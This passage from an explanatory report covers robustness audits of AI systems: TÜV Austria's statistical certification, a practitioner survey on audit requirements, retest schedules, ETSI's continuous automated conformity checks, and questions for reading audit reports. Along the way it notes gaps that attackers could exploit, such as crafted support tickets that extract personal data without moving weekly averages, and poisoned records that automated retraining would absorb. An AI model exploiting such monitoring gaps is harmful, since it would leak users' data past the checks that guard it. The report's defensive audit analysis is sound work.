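The TÜV Austria catalogue instead uses an approach that Schweighofer and colleagues call functional trustworthiness. The provider must define where the system will operate, set minimum performance requirements, and pass a statistical test on data sampled independently from that setting. The developers must not see the test data. The definition must include the sampling method, so an outsider can draw a similar sample and repeat the test.

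An example in the white paper shows why the sampling method matters. A system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contained equal numbers of blue and red parts, 80% accuracy would mean that the system judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly. The photo service has the same problem because weapons are rare among its uploads, so its criterion counts only weapon photos.

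Sampling works less well for attacks, because an attacker picks the worst input instead of a typical one. The tester can sample the starting photos at random, but the result still depends on how well the tester attacks them. TÜV Austria therefore asks for an analysis of possible attacks, an assessment of possible defences and a test with up-to-date attack algorithms. A provider that has installed a defence must also measure how much it improves protection. As of September 2025, its catalogue left data poisoning and privacy attacks to future work, so a certificate under that edition is little evidence of protection against either.

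The provider also helps to set the minimum, because Schweighofer and colleagues tie the strictness of the test to the residual risk that the developers are willing to accept. As with the AICM, a provider could therefore choose a weak limit and pass. The two kinds of catalogue differ less than they first appear to, but under TÜV Austria's approach the weak limit is at least a number that the provider has to defend.

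TÜV Austria sells these audits under a scheme that is not accredited. The certificate confirms that a system meets the criteria in the company's own catalogue, but it does not replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires.

### What practitioners want from an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what any robustness audit should include. They searched the research literature, kept 74 studies out of 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements, among them a defined scope, access for the auditor, documented limits and repeated assessment. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and 81.20% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". A 44th requirement, on outside components, was added later and not rated.

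The survey measured opinions about the requirements, which no one has yet tried in real audits. Nobody knows, therefore, whether they lead to better audits or help two auditors reach the same conclusion about the same system. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people tend to agree with statements in favour of robustness and good governance.

The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. About 40% had less than a year's experience assessing or auditing robustness, and 41% had one to three years. Only about a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. 57% of respondents were aged 18 to 24. The 128 valid answers came from 1,720 invitations.

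Agreement ranged only from about 72% to 88%, which suggests that respondents did not separate the essential requirements from the merely useful ones. Making audit tools compatible with the provider's systems scored highest. Compatibility is convenient, but it is unlikely to matter more than independent review, which scored 76%. The list is a reasonable checklist for planning an audit, as long as nobody reads the percentages as a ranking.

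The written comments are more informative. Several respondents objected to confusing audits with engineering. An auditor should ask what adversarial training achieved and what drawbacks it had, not conclude that a model is robust because the provider used it. Others wanted common terms and reporting rules without a fixed set of tools. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly advise standards bodies to standardise how providers support their claims instead of prescribing one test or threshold.

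### When to test again

A statistical result holds only for the model tested. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that even a small change to the parameters invalidates the result. If this were applied literally, the photo service would need a full attack test every week.

Few providers could afford that, and some of the practitioners surveyed warned against reassessing a system after every minor change. A workable plan matches the test to the event:

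| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining | A stored set of known attacks, plus accuracy for each class |
| New model design, starting model or defence | The full adaptive test |
| New data source or upload filter | The poison-insertion test |
| Higher query limit, new type of input or new tool | The threat model, then every test it affects |
| A newly published attack on similar systems | That attack, adapted to the service |
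| An incident, or an unexplained change in the model's scores | The suspected attack and variations on it |
| A year without any of these | Everything |

The result of a full test does not carry over to a later version of the model just because that version passes a rerun of stored attacks. If the week 48 model had the full test and seven later versions have passed only this routine check, an honest test report would include both facts.

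Some of these events are outside the provider's control. The firm that supplies the mail assistant's language model may update it without notice, so the provider should either require a fixed version by contract or rerun the stored attacks daily to detect changes.

### Continuous auditing under TS 104 008

ETSI published TS 104 008, a voluntary technical specification, in January 2026 to replace occasional audits with continuous automated checks. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require this approach, but expects future harmonised standards to require it.

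The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system and turns them into a machine-readable file that lists the risks, a metric for each requirement, a threshold and a method of measurement. Software then takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. It does this on a schedule, whenever a new model goes live, and after events such as a fall in performance or a security anomaly. If a result misses its threshold, the status changes or lapses until the provider corrects the problem.

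The provider can run the whole process as a self-assessment, or give an outside auditor or certification body a direct feed of the results. ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that a certification body could renew or revoke automatically. In every version, the provider chooses the metrics and writes the criteria, though an outside auditor may have to approve them "where applicable".

One of ETSI's worked examples shows how much the result depends on those choices. An assistant summarises customers' support tickets, and software scans its outputs and logs for personal data such as names and phone numbers. The threshold is 0.5% and the measured rate in the sample report is 0.3%, so the system counts as conformant.

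The example omits the number of items scanned. If it was 1,000, the scan found three leaks, and the true rate could be as high as nearly 0.8%. If the scan found 12 leaks in 4,000 items, the observed rate would still be 0.3%, but the true rate could be only as high as just under 0.5%. The scanner will also miss some personal data. If it finds only half the leaks and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.6%, which is over the limit. ETSI requires providers to identify such sources of uncertainty but only recommends that they quantify them, and the sample report gives no figures for them.

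The scan also covers only normal operation. Nobody in the example tries to make the assistant reveal anything, although ETSI cites Article 15 of the AI Act as a source for the requirement. An attacker who writes a ticket to extract information might succeed every time without changing the weekly average.

Following ETSI's other example could do harm during an attack. In it, a model forecasts sales for an online shop, and the software compares recent data with the training data. The difference exceeds its threshold, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the planned correction is to retrain on recent data. Retraining makes sense if customers' habits have changed, but if someone has been feeding false records into the system, it would train the model on them. A provider should find out why the data changed before it lets the correction run.

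Continuous auditing is still an improvement for a service that changes every week, because an automatic check could report a broken filter the same day instead of at the next yearly audit. It works best for controls and stored attacks, which software can repeat exactly. Adaptive attacks are harder to automate because they must change with the defence, but the automated searches by Nasr and colleagues suggest that providers could schedule some of them too.

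Providers can also use their suppliers' results. The mail assistant's software could query the conformity status of the rented language model and include it in its own status. The model's status is only as reliable as the supplier's thresholds, so the provider should ask for the measurements behind it.

### Questions to ask about an audit report

A customer who receives an audit report can learn a good deal from a few questions:

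1. Which version did the testers attack, and how many versions have gone live since then?
2. What result would have counted as a failure, and who fixed that limit before the test?
3. Did the testers know the defences and adapt their attacks to them?
4. How many separate cases did they try, how many attacks succeeded, and what is the upper bound?
5. What could the auditor not inspect, and which conclusions rest on the provider's word?
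6. Which attacks did the provider leave out, which risks did it accept, and when do those decisions expire?
7. How much ordinary accuracy did the countermeasures cost?
8. Which events since the audit should have led to a new test, and did anyone run it?
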